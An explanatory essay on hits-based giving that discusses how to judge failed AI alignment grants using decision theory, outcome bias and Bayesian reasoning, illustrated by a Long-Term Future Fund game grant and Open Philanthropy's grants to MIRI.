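# Hits-based giving and how to judge alignment grants that did not pay off

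## What hits-based giving is, and what it means for a grant to fail

Hits-based giving is an approach to philanthropy in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes, called hits, to outweigh the failures. The approach guided early philanthropic funding of AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and some of that research has since ended without a hit. Those grants are hard to judge because a funder who expects most projects to fail will see mostly failures whether the strategy is sound or careless.

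The main statement of the approach is *Hits-based giving* (2016), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote that the organization was open to supporting work more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, recalled in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the partners wanted to apply GiveWell's concern for cost-effectiveness to fields with less evidence and more risk. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving's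 *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the staff now worked with many donors, while outsiders still equated the old name with Good Ventures or confused it with better-known organizations. The word "open" also no longer fit, because as the organization grew it had given up its early practice of publishing notes from nearly every expert conversation. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and had funded AI safety for a decade.

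### The case for improbable successes

Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value times its probability. Karnofsky illustrates it with two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The risky grant's expected value is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented,

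so he would call the two equally promising. He admits that real grants rarely allow a precise estimate. Nothing in the method favors risk as such, and a long shot has to earn its place by the size of the prize and the honesty of the odds. At a 1% chance, the same prize would be worth 50 deaths prevented, a tenth of what the safe grant buys.

In a talk whose transcript GiveWell (2017) published, Karnofsky described hits-based giving as making ten bets, accepting that nine may have no impact, and counting on the tenth to make up for the rest. But ten independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, will produce no successes about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so a funder can judge the odds correctly and still have no successes.

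Karnofsky begins his case for hits-based giving with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick alone funded the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent years funding a legal movement whose success nobody could predict, and it changed the American legal profession. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, regardless of whether the effects were good. A portfolio with one such project and many failures would still be strong.

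The case for hits-based giving may suffer from survivorship bias, because few people write books about donors whose gambles failed. Karnofsky raises this problem in a footnote and replies that the successful donors he cites would probably have appeared on fairly short lists of the prominent philanthropists in their fields, so he was not choosing them from a large pool. This helps a little by limiting the number of donors, but it doesn't show how many projects failed for each success, which is needed to support the argument. Finding out whether rare successes make up for the failures would take data on many grants.

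Karnofsky's next argument is that philanthropists are well placed to fund work that is unproven, slow or hard to explain. They have less money than governments or investors, but they need neither a profit nor the approval of a wide public. His last argument is an analogy with venture capital, where a few enormous winners account for most of the returns. He thinks the analogy understates his case, since a philanthropist has even more freedom than an investor to wait and to fail.

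The analogy with investing fails for the worst outcomes. One objection in the discussion around *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that shares in a limited company can never be worth less than nothing to their owners, however much harm the company does, whereas a grant can do net damage. In AI, examples include work that speeds up dangerous capabilities or intensifies competition between laboratories. Karnofsky's example gives the 90% outcome a value of exactly zero, but for an alignment grant that value is an assumption that ought to be checked.

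### The rules Karnofsky drops and the ones he keeps

Karnofsky lists several rules that he considers sound for much decision-making but wrong for hits-based giving. He rejects rules that would systematically discourage the biggest hits imaginable. Requiring strong evidence would do this, because good evidence usually takes a long and well-funded effort to produce, and a funder who waits for it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored. He also rejects requiring a high chance of success. He does not defer to expert consensus either, because early work that changes expert opinion is a strong candidate for a hit, though he would take it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with him.

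He also gives up on fully justifying grants in writing. Staff who know they must defend a grant in public may avoid cases that rest on scattered, hard-to-summarize information. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff recommend grants in internal write-ups, which other staff "translated" for the public once the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas. Anyone who later judges a grant from the public page alone may miss reasons, good or bad, that influenced the people who approved it.

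The essay is most open to criticism for tolerating intellectual bubbles and conflicts of interest. Karnofsky lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and he thought that excluding such people's advice would lose too much. He proposes disclosure to decision-makers, an active search for counterarguments, and input from staff without the same ties as safeguards. Still, a small circle convinced of something that outsiders reject could have found a great early bet or could be sharing a mistake, a risk Karnofsky acknowledges and accepts.

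Hits-based giving relies on a set of working principles. Staff should ask how important, neglected, and tractable a problem is. They should consider a project's best plausible outcome as a proxy for its importance, and the worst to decide how much caution and checking it needs. They should understand a field deeply or find someone trustworthy who does, and know the other funders well enough to tell an overlooked idea from one those funders rejected for good reason. Few people should make the decisions, because compromise among many tends to produce defensible choices but rarely extraordinary ones. Strong leaders should get money with few conditions.

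By 2017 some of this had become procedure. In the talk that GiveWell published, Karnofsky described internal write-ups that were supposed to include predictions, with probabilities, and ways the grant could go wrong. About half of a program officer's money was to go to grants that convinced Karnofsky and Tuna, and another 40% to grants they could at least imagine being convinced by. The last 10% could go to grants that made no sense to them.

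### Risk-taking and arrogance

If funders may ignore evidence, experts and the odds, it may be hard to tell a bold funder from a deluded one. Karnofsky uses "arrogance" as shorthand for overconfident views based on too little investigation and reflection, and he names three differences between arrogance and bold giving that he says an observer could see.

A hits-based funder differs from an arrogant one in three ways. First, it can be excited about an idea and still say plainly how the idea might be wrong, while an arrogant funder is certain and talks accordingly. Second, it works to understand the case against a project as well as the case for it, even if some objections never get an answer that satisfies everyone. Third, it respects other people and doesn't deceive or coerce them to serve its cause.

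These three criteria are the funder's own standard for a well-made risky bet, and all of them concern conduct that leaves evidence before the result is known. Karnofsky also says the public record should include the main pros and cons, the most important premises, the process the staff followed, and what a reader could do to reach a confident view of their own. A grant with all of this on record has passed a meaningful test, even if it failed.

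This test is incomplete, though. A funder could be candid, diligent and decent and still put the odds at 10% when the available facts supported 1%. The standard is better for detecting bad faith and laziness than bad estimates, and the organization that wrote it is also the one that would be judged by it.

### How the funder describes risk now

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an explainer from late 2025, repeats the two-grant example and most of the 2016 argument. It adds that the staff suspect their models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and that they treat this as a practical reason to favor lower-risk grants even where a riskier one looks better in theory. It is also firmer about goals, saying that the staff do not fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like. Grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts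 over time.

Berger has also changed his view. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very speculative, and now thinks that grants in the middle can compete. However, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he warns that growth and more donors will tempt the organization toward caution, and he wants it to keep making "occasionally weird-seeming bets." His evidence includes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, now a large training program for AI safety researchers. This example has the same weakness as the Green Revolution, because he chose it knowing how it turned out.

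By September 2026 the bets had become much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding are on track to pass $1 billion for the year, up from $168 million in 2024. Investigations are shorter, and a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of other new organizations, offers smaller initial funding. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can receive $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months, and more if the work goes well. For grants of $20 million to $200 million or more, the staff expect "a meaningful likelihood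 of success."

"We expected it to fail" is a fair defense of a small speculative grant, but a much weaker defense of a very large one that the funder approved because success looked reasonably likely.

### A good decision and a good result

Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards. Suppose two funders each pay $1 million for what they believe is a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. One has sound reasons for the figure. The other could have learned from a week of phone calls that the true chance was 1%. The second funder made a bad decision, because its ignorance was avoidable, but both grants will probably prevent no deaths.

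Three errors make it hard to separate a decision from its outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its outcome even with all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Psychologists have tested for both in experiments. Sunk-cost bias is the tendency to let unrecoverable money or effort influence the choice to continue, and it matters most when a grant comes up for renewal.

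### Four endings that all go by the name of failure

"The grant failed" can describe quite different events, and they bear on the original decision in different ways.

Some grants fail because researchers tested the idea and it did not work. Funders who practice hits-based giving expect failures of this kind. The result is evidence about the idea and may save others from trying it. Whether the funder should have predicted the failure is a separate question.

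Sometimes a grant fails because people leave or the project stalls before the idea is tested. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that some of its science grants stall or are never completed. Such a failure is weak evidence about the idea and stronger evidence about the funder's judgment of people, which Karnofsky's method depends on. Several of these failures would raise doubts about that judgment that several clean negative results would not.

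Some projects end because their funding stopped, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the grantee. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post from inside Coefficient Giving, mentions a call for proposals that staff closed because they needed their time for other work. A funder can also change its mind about a whole cause. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, said that in such a case Open Philanthropy would cut its support slowly, on a schedule, so that others could plan. Donors can also lose money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major AI safety donors, including Moskovitz, hold much of their wealth in assets tied to AI, so a crash in AI company valuations could end sound projects along with weak ones. Funders also stop paying because a team has stalled or an idea seems to have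 failed, and those cases belong with the other kinds of ending.

Sometimes nobody can tell what a grant achieved, especially in alignment. Coefficient Giving warns founders on its Project Tailwind page that they may work for years toward an outcome that is nearly impossible to measure, the absence of a catastrophe. The rule that staff must know what success would look like helps only in part, because they can usually check only intermediate goals. A team may publish every paper and train every student it promised, and the funder may still not know whether the risk went down. Meeting its milestones does not make such a grant a hit, though the money may have had an effect even if no hit is visible.

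## What one failure can show about the decision behind it: the theory

Decision analysts, who study how people should choose when they cannot be sure of the results, agree that a gamble that failed may still have been a good decision. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that every real decision is a bet, and that its quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome." He called this a very familiar elementary point. On his view, a $1 million grant with a real 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths was worth making, even if the grantee later gave up.

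The rule also applies to bets that pay off. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, a paper that discusses outcome bias, gives the example of a lottery. The winner was lucky and deserves no praise for foresight. If anything, both the winner and the losers deserve blame for playing, since lotteries pay out far less on average than they take in.

The decision to buy a lottery ticket is easy to judge because anyone can look up the odds. With an alignment grant, a judge has to work out what the odds were, or what the funder had reason to think they were, and the outcome may be one of the few clues available.

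### Who knew what, and when

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, sorted information about a decision's possible results by who has it. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew when choosing. Judge information is what only the judge knows when judging. Joint information is what both know at those times. The decision-maker and the judge can be the same person at different times, as when a funder reviews its own past grants.

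For a research grant, actor information might include phone calls with references, an unpublished draft, and a staff member's impression of the team's leader. The scientific literature at the time is joint information if both the actor and the judge have read it. The outcome and whatever the field has learned since are judge information.

Information the funder could not have had at the time has no direct bearing on how good the decision was. Suppose a mathematician proves in 2023 that a research program funded in 2019 could never have worked. The proof is a good reason to stop funding the program, but it does not make the 2019 grant a mistake.

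A judge can check joint information by reading the same papers and asking what odds they supported. Actor information is harder to recover, and in hits-based giving it may make up most of the case for a grant. Some of it is known to only one staff member. At Open Philanthropy in 2016, Karnofsky and Tuna questioned staff about the arguments that looked most doubtful, but never required them to explain all of their thinking.

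### When the outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey think someone judging a decision may use its outcome as a clue to what the decision maker knew, and to improve later decisions of the same kind.

A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably guess at it from the result. If a space shuttle explodes and the judge knows nothing else, it is sensible to presume that someone made a bad decision. Outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew, as a funder defending its old grants may well have. But an outcome does not show what the decision-maker valued, so a failed grant would not settle a disagreement about whether AI risk deserves any philanthropic money.

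The more the judge knows about what the staff saw, the less useful the outcome is as evidence about their decision. If the funder shares everything the staff saw, the outcome adds no further evidence. A judge who still rates the decision lower because the grant failed is showing outcome bias, as many participants in Baron and Hershey's experiments did.

Baron and Hershey explain the other use with playing cards. Someone who draws from an ordinary deck, putting each card back, learns nothing about the share of red cards because they already know it is half, but they would learn a little from every card in a deck of unknown composition. In one questionnaire, Baron and Hershey asked students to imagine a fellow student choosing between two such decks, with a $20 prize for drawing a red card.

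Suppose a player initially thinks that every possible share of red in the mystery deck is equally likely. The chance of drawing red is then 1/2, the same as for the ordinary deck. If the player tries the mystery deck and draws black, the chance of red on the next draw falls to 1/3, and the player should switch. The first choice was still not a mistake, because both decks offered the same odds and only a draw from the mystery deck could give the player useful information for the next round.

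A funder can drop a line of research after a failure without conceding that the first grant was wrong. One failure should also change the estimated odds of a long shot only slightly. If a funder's estimate of a 10% chance of success is as strong as evidence from one success in ten earlier tries, another failure lowers it to one in eleven, or about 9%.

Baron and Hershey add that people can learn from outcomes in this way only within a sequence of similar decisions. This limits what a funder of unusual ideas can learn, since it may never see another grant like the one that failed. But the same staff will choose other long shots, so a failure that reveals a flaw in how they choose can be useful even if the idea never comes up again.

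### A dispute about judging by outcomes

Psychologists have disagreed about how much of this judging by outcomes is an error. In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Lipshitz asked officers in the Israel Defense Forces to evaluate four versions of one military decision. In two versions the decision-maker obeyed orders, and in the other two he disobeyed them to take the appropriate action. One decision of each kind succeeded and one failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified, although the cases were otherwise identical.

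Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, objected that research of this kind had not established that judging by outcomes is a bias. The objection matters because, as their 1988 paper shows, people who take outcomes into account may be making a fair guess about what the decision-maker knew. An officer reading a short case might suppose that a commander who disobeyed orders and won had seen something the summary left out. To demonstrate a bias, an experimenter has to tell the judges everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

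Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An ordinary example of that fallacy is concluding that it rained because the street is wet, given that rain makes streets wet. The version for decisions would be concluding that a decision was probably bad because its outcome was bad, given that bad decisions tend to produce bad outcomes. Lipshitz also argued that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether they are wrong to do so.

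He is right that a bad outcome does not mean the decision was probably bad. A street sweeper might have made a street wet, and in a town where it almost never rains, that could be the better guess. But if bad outcomes are more common after bad decisions than after good ones, a bad outcome makes it more likely than before that the decision was bad. How much more likely depends on the size of that difference, which is tiny for hits-based giving. This is enough to defend Hershey and Baron's point that judging by outcomes can be reasonable, but not enough to condemn a grant because it failed.

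### What a single failure is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that well-chosen grants have a 10% chance of becoming hits and badly chosen grants have a 2% chance, and that a judge starts out thinking a grant is equally likely to be either kind. If a hit prevents 5,000 deaths, a well-chosen grant prevents 500 on average and a badly chosen one 100, so the difference matters a great deal to the funder.

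The grant fails. Failure follows 90% of good bets and 98% of bad ones, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this was a good bet is now

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.48.

The judge has moved from 50% to 48%. The change is small because the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true, is close to 1. Here it is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and a ratio of exactly 1 would leave the judge's estimate unchanged. Even if bad bets had no chance of success, the ratio would be 0.90 and the judge would end up at 47%.

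A hit would be much more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.02, or 5, so it would raise the probability of a good bet from 50% to 83%. That leaves one chance in six that the bet was bad and the funder got lucky. But if the judge instead had good reason to think that this funder makes five bad bets for every good one, a hit would raise the probability of a good bet only to 50%.

A failed grant therefore doesn't justify presuming a bad decision, as the shuttle explosion did. Well-run launches almost never end in an explosion, so an explosion is far more probable after a bad decision, but long shots usually fail whoever picks them. Outsiders have the most reason to rely on outcomes when a funder's reasons are hidden, yet most of a hits-based funder's outcomes are failures, from which outsiders can learn very little.

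A failure is stronger evidence of a bad decision when the funder expected success. Suppose that a well-chosen large grant succeeds 60% of the time and a badly chosen one 20%. One failure then lowers the probability that the decision was good from 50% to 33%. That drop is far larger than a failed long shot would cause, though it doesn't prove the decision was bad.

### How a grant failed matters more than whether it did

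A judge can usually learn more about a grant than that it failed. Suppose an inquiry finds that a key premise of the project was false and that specialists already knew this when the funder approved the money. A careful funder could miss such an error, since no one reads everything, but a careless one should miss it much more often. If inquiries find such an error after 5% of good decisions and 40% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio is 1/8, and the probability that the decision was good falls from 50% to 11%.

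| What the judge learns | How often after good decisions | How often after bad decisions | Probability the decision was good (starting at 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant was a hit | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| The grant failed | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| Specialists already knew a key premise was false | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| A thorough inquiry found no such premise | 95% | 60% | 61% |

The last row follows from the one above it. If finding a false premise would count against the funder, then looking hard and not finding one must count in its favor. If the rates in the last two rows also hold among failed grants alone, a failed grant for which the inquiry found no false premise would stand at about 59%, higher than before anyone knew the result.

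A small grant for a video game shows how much rates like these matter. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which backs small speculative projects and many projects in AI safety, approved $100,000 for the company Lone Pine Games to make a game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. *Review of past grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the grant when no game had appeared, and several of the fund's staff joined the discussion.

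The grant's main evaluator wrote that the lack of output made it "bad in-retrospect" and that he probably would not make it again. By Edwards's standard, that is a remark about the outcome. He also defended the decision, saying that most early-stage entrepreneurial projects produce nothing. Another commenter thought this missed the point, because although nobody can predict whether a game will become popular, there should be little doubt that it will get made. On this view, a pattern of missing products would suggest that the fund was vetting people badly.

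The two disagree about how much more often badly chosen projects of this kind produce nothing than well-chosen ones. If well-chosen projects produce nothing 20% of the time and badly chosen ones 60%, the missing game lowers the probability of a good decision from 50% to 25%. If the evaluator is right about start-ups and the figures are more like 60% and 80%, the probability falls only to 43%. They could narrow the disagreement with data on comparable projects, but not by arguing about this one game.

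Some of the best evidence about this grant is independent of its failure. One commenter pointed to an earlier game about AI risk, Universal Paperclips, which drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days and was, in his view, very well made. He knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of it. The evaluator replied that several people had told him they found safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. They disagreed about how large a hit an AI safety game could be. The fund could have asked that question in July 2022, and the answer would be just as relevant to the decision if Lone Pine had finished its game.

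### Sound reasoning from careless research

A funder that relied on a premise already known to be false, without realizing it, may still have reasoned well from the information it had. Whether its decision counts as good then depends on whether its ignorance excuses the mistake.

*Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* holds that a judge should consider the information the decision-maker had "or failed to obtain." The Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain*, a teaching guide, compares a decision to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. By either standard, good reasoning does not make up for careless research. Judging a funder only on what it actually knew would have the absurd result that it could improve its decisions by avoiding objections, since it could not have weighed any it never heard.

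Decision quality therefore covers what the funder could reasonably have found out. How much research is reasonable depends on the size of the grant, because research takes time and small grants do not justify much of it. In the discussion of the video game, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund put its average grant at about $40,000 and GiveWell's at more than $5 million, and warned donors not to expect the same rigor. Another manager said that tying payments to concrete results could easily double the time it takes to evaluate an application. A month of checking would be wasteful for a $40,000 grant, but skipping it would be hard to defend for the $160 million that Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution.

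Hindsight makes this standard easy to abuse. Baron and Hershey note that "they should have gathered more information" is as true after a good outcome as after a bad one, but that a bad outcome brings the thought to mind. A judge can guard against this by imagining that the grant had been a hit. If the judge would then have praised the grantmaker for acting quickly on the same few phone calls, the grant's failure is no reason to call that negligent.

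A funder can also do sloppy research and happen to be right about the odds. Suppose it puts the chance of a hit at 10% because an enthusiastic friend said so, and a proper investigation would have reached 10% as well. A careful funder would have made the same grant, so it is hard to call the grant a mistake. But with the same sloppy method, the funder would have approved a grant with a 1% chance just as readily. It got away with it, the phrase the Decision Education Foundation uses for someone who goes a year without car insurance and has no accident. It seems sensible to conclude that the grant was fine and that the funder deserves less trust with the next one.

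### When a failed grant does harm

The calculations so far treat a failure as worth zero. Some grants do worse than nothing. Take the familiar grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, and add a 10% chance that it causes 3,000. In the remaining 80% of cases nothing happens. Its expected value is

0.1 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 200 deaths prevented,

and not 500. The safe grant that certainly prevents 500 deaths is now clearly better. If the chance of harm rose to about 17%, the risky grant would be worth nothing at all.

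*Hits- or misses-based giving*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats hits-based giving as a safe variant of what it calls "hits- or misses-based" giving. In the safe variant, a failed grant loses only the money. An alignment funder cannot assume that its own giving is of this kind.

Funders do draw this distinction, though their labels don't always make it clear. The Long-Term Future Fund separates the risk that a grant achieves little from the risk that it does significant damage. Its published risk ratings cover only the first, and its managers aim to avoid grants that risk serious harm. A donor who reads "high-risk" has therefore accepted only the risk that the grant achieves little. Coefficient Giving accepts that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome, such as a clumsy advocacy campaign that sets back its own cause, and it looks for projects whose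 worst case is acceptable.

The original odds of a grant should include an estimate of the harm it could do. A funder that left this out overrated the grant, even if no harm followed. Actual harm is also stronger evidence of a bad decision than an ordinary failure is. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that careful screening leaves a 2% chance of damage and poor screening a 10% chance. Damage then lowers the probability that the decision was good from 50% to about 17%. But damage may be hard to see, as when a research paper helps both safety teams and the engineers racing to build stronger models. A judge who counts every unmeasured harm as zero will rate such grants too highly.

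People also disagree about what to count. In the discussion of the video game, one commenter wanted funders to include the backlash from odd-looking grants, which might put off new recruits. A fund manager answered that his own grantmaking did not consider such effects, at least not in the naive way suggested. Either position is defensible, but a funder should choose one before complaints arrive. When a grant does nothing, the judge should not subtract the deaths that the safe grant would have prevented, because comparing the two grants' expected values already accounts for them.

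### Can any failure count against a hits-based funder?

Critics object that hits-based giving can excuse any failure. A funder that expects nine grants in ten to fail can say that each failed grant was one of the nine. If it explains every failure this way, it never identifies a mistake it could learn from.

The arithmetic supports part of this. Failure by itself lowers a judge's confidence in the decision only from 50% to 48%, so the funder can reasonably dismiss the bare fact that a grant failed. But relying on a premise that specialists had already refuted, or overlooking harm entirely, can count heavily against a decision, and hits-based giving does not excuse either.

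A funder can explain these failures away afterwards. If a key premise turns out to be false, its staff can say that the premise was never key, and if there is no game, they can say that they were really betting on a talented person. They may believe this, since people remember their reasons imperfectly. Hits-based giving can be tested one grant at a time only if the funder said beforehand what would count against the bet.

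No later discovery could contradict an honest caveat such as "We could be wrong about a lot here." A useful statement names something that is more likely to turn up if the bet is bad. For example, a funder might write that an alignment project depends on a method continuing to work in larger models. If the method later breaks down in those models, the idea has failed, but the grant may still have been sound. If someone had already published the breakdown before the grant, the staff should have known, and the decision looks bad. Forecasts about intermediate steps also help. If someone gives a 90% chance that the team will have a working prototype within a year, a missing prototype counts heavily against that forecast.

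The fund's staff defended the video game grant by noting that in mid-2022 money for this kind of work was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find, so a weaker grant could qualify for funding. This argument is legitimate, because a funder's alternatives are part of the decision. But without such a record, later readers cannot tell whether the staff knowingly lowered their standard at the time or came up with this explanation when the game failed to appear. A dated sentence in the file would have shown which. One commenter asked funds to label their hits-based grants in advance, which would stop anyone from choosing the label after seeing the result, whether to flatter the funder or to attack it.

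A hits-based funder might object that such requirements will push its staff toward tidy projects with measurable goals, when the largest hits rarely look tidy at the start. That is a real danger if the statement has to persuade the public, but a dated internal note naming the main premise and the main worry doesn't have to persuade anyone. A more serious problem is that the funder writes its own conditions and can choose ones that will never be met. An outsider can check for this by asking how likely the condition was to be met if the bet was a bad one, since the funder risked nothing by writing down a condition that would hardly ever be met even then.

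Another way to test the approach would be to count hits across many grants. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, proposed such a study in the same year as Karnofsky's essay and offered $1,500 to get it done. A count could show that a funder's hits are too rare to make up for its failures, but it would not identify which of the failed grants had been bad decisions.

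## What the funder wrote down beforehand: Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are a good test of how far a funder's written reasoning from before a grant can settle whether a failed grant was a good decision. Open Philanthropy explained its first grant at length, including its doubts, and MIRI later announced that its main research effort had largely failed. MIRI is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It spent years writing and speaking about the dangers of advanced AI, moved to technical research in 2013, and much later turned to policy work.

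Open Philanthropy gave MIRI four general support grants, totaling about $14.6 million, which MIRI could spend as it saw fit. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work.

| Awarded | Amount | Reasons published with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | A long account of the review, the doubts and the conditions for renewal |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Two reasons for giving more, and sooner, than planned |
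| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | A reference to earlier write-ups and to a committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | The same reference |

Open Philanthropy explained the 2016 grant far more fully than any of the others, though it makes up about 3% of the total. It gave almost no explanation for the 2020 grant, which makes up more than half.

### The 2016 review

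In 2016 most of MIRI's research belonged to an agenda called Agent Foundations, mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI thought the designers of an advanced AI would probably make disastrous mistakes without this understanding. The work didn't fit into any academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy found it so hard to assess that it set up a special review.

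MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it leaned toward work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what an extra hire would contribute. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

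Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei served as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. MIRI had asked to keep the remaining item, an unpublished result on "logical induction," confidential, so the outside reviewers did not see it. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda was supposed to make AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a full day to compare impressions.

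The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, except for one paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisers' view by saying that an intelligent graduate student working without supervision might produce about as much as the five pieces in one to three years. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, although the five pieces were only a selection from its work. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI, but some thought that versions of the agenda could be valuable.

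### MIRI's prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed

MIRI had expected this. Soares (2016), then its executive director, had emailed Nick Beckstead, the grant's main investigator, his predictions about the review. He gave an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call one of the papers good, and a 20% chance for another. MIRI's explanation was that reviewers would need far more back-and-forth than they had time for, and would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

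If MIRI was right about this, a bad review was about as likely for good research as for weak research, and Open Philanthropy learned very little from one. But anyone who thought the research was weak would also have predicted bad reviews, so MIRI deserves little credit for predicting them. Its explanation needs other evidence, and some of that evidence counts against it. The outside reviewer of the Fallenstein and Kumar paper was impressed, so someone outside MIRI could see merit in its unfamiliar work. Dewey also found that the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, which would be surprising if they had failed to understand them.

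Christiano had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers and was also the most optimistic about MIRI, which Open Philanthropy took as a reason to doubt its own verdict. Open Philanthropy's staff thought MIRI had warned them only about the outside reviews, but MIRI had meant the warning to cover the advisers' reviews too and was surprised by how much these counted in the decision.

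### Why $500,000 and not $1.5 million a year

Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had doubts about Agent Foundations. It thought one could make a case for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 because it thought that amount would best signal its attitude. It expected to give similar sums to fairly strong academic groups.

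Part of Open Philanthropy's case for giving MIRI any money was a hits-based argument. Its staff might be wrong to doubt MIRI's research, the research would be very valuable if they were, and few traditional funders would support it.

Other reasons did not depend on the research succeeding. MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values since at least 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and the advisers and staff agreed that it should receive some support in recognition. Its senior people had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them for it. That part of the grant could not fail, because it paid for past services. The staff also hoped that MIRI would bring more people into a tiny field, keep up its unusually pessimistic scrutiny of standard methods, and do some good that nobody could foresee, as it had when it helped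 to start other organizations.

Open Philanthropy also wrote down how MIRI could do harm. It thought MIRI's often undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole problem, and might do so again.

This was a good decision, judged by what the funder wrote down beforehand. The funder made a modest grant for research it doubted, declined to give three times as much, and explained both choices. That judgment should stand even if Agent Foundations never helps anyone build a safer AI. The decision's weakness is that it rested on so many separate reasons that hardly any single discovery could have shown it to be wrong.

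The conditions for renewal have a similar weakness. Open Philanthropy expected to renew after one year and to reassess MIRI in depth after two. To renew at that point, it would probably need to see a stronger and more easily checked case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or "new positive impact along some other dimension." A group could meet the last condition without making any research progress, for example by running a good workshop.

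### The missing probability

The advisers strongly agreed that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

People can later check whether the forecast's condition was met, but the grant page doesn't include a probability for it. Suppose the research would be worthless if deep learning met that condition and equally valuable in every other case. If the staff put the chance of that at 10%, the forecast should have lowered the agenda's expected value by 10%, and if they put it at 60%, by 60%.

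The nearest figure comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published three months before the grant. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and thought that deep learning plus perhaps one to three breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough. His 10% is a minimum for all methods combined, so the probability for deep learning alone could have been lower, or much higher, since he gave no maximum.

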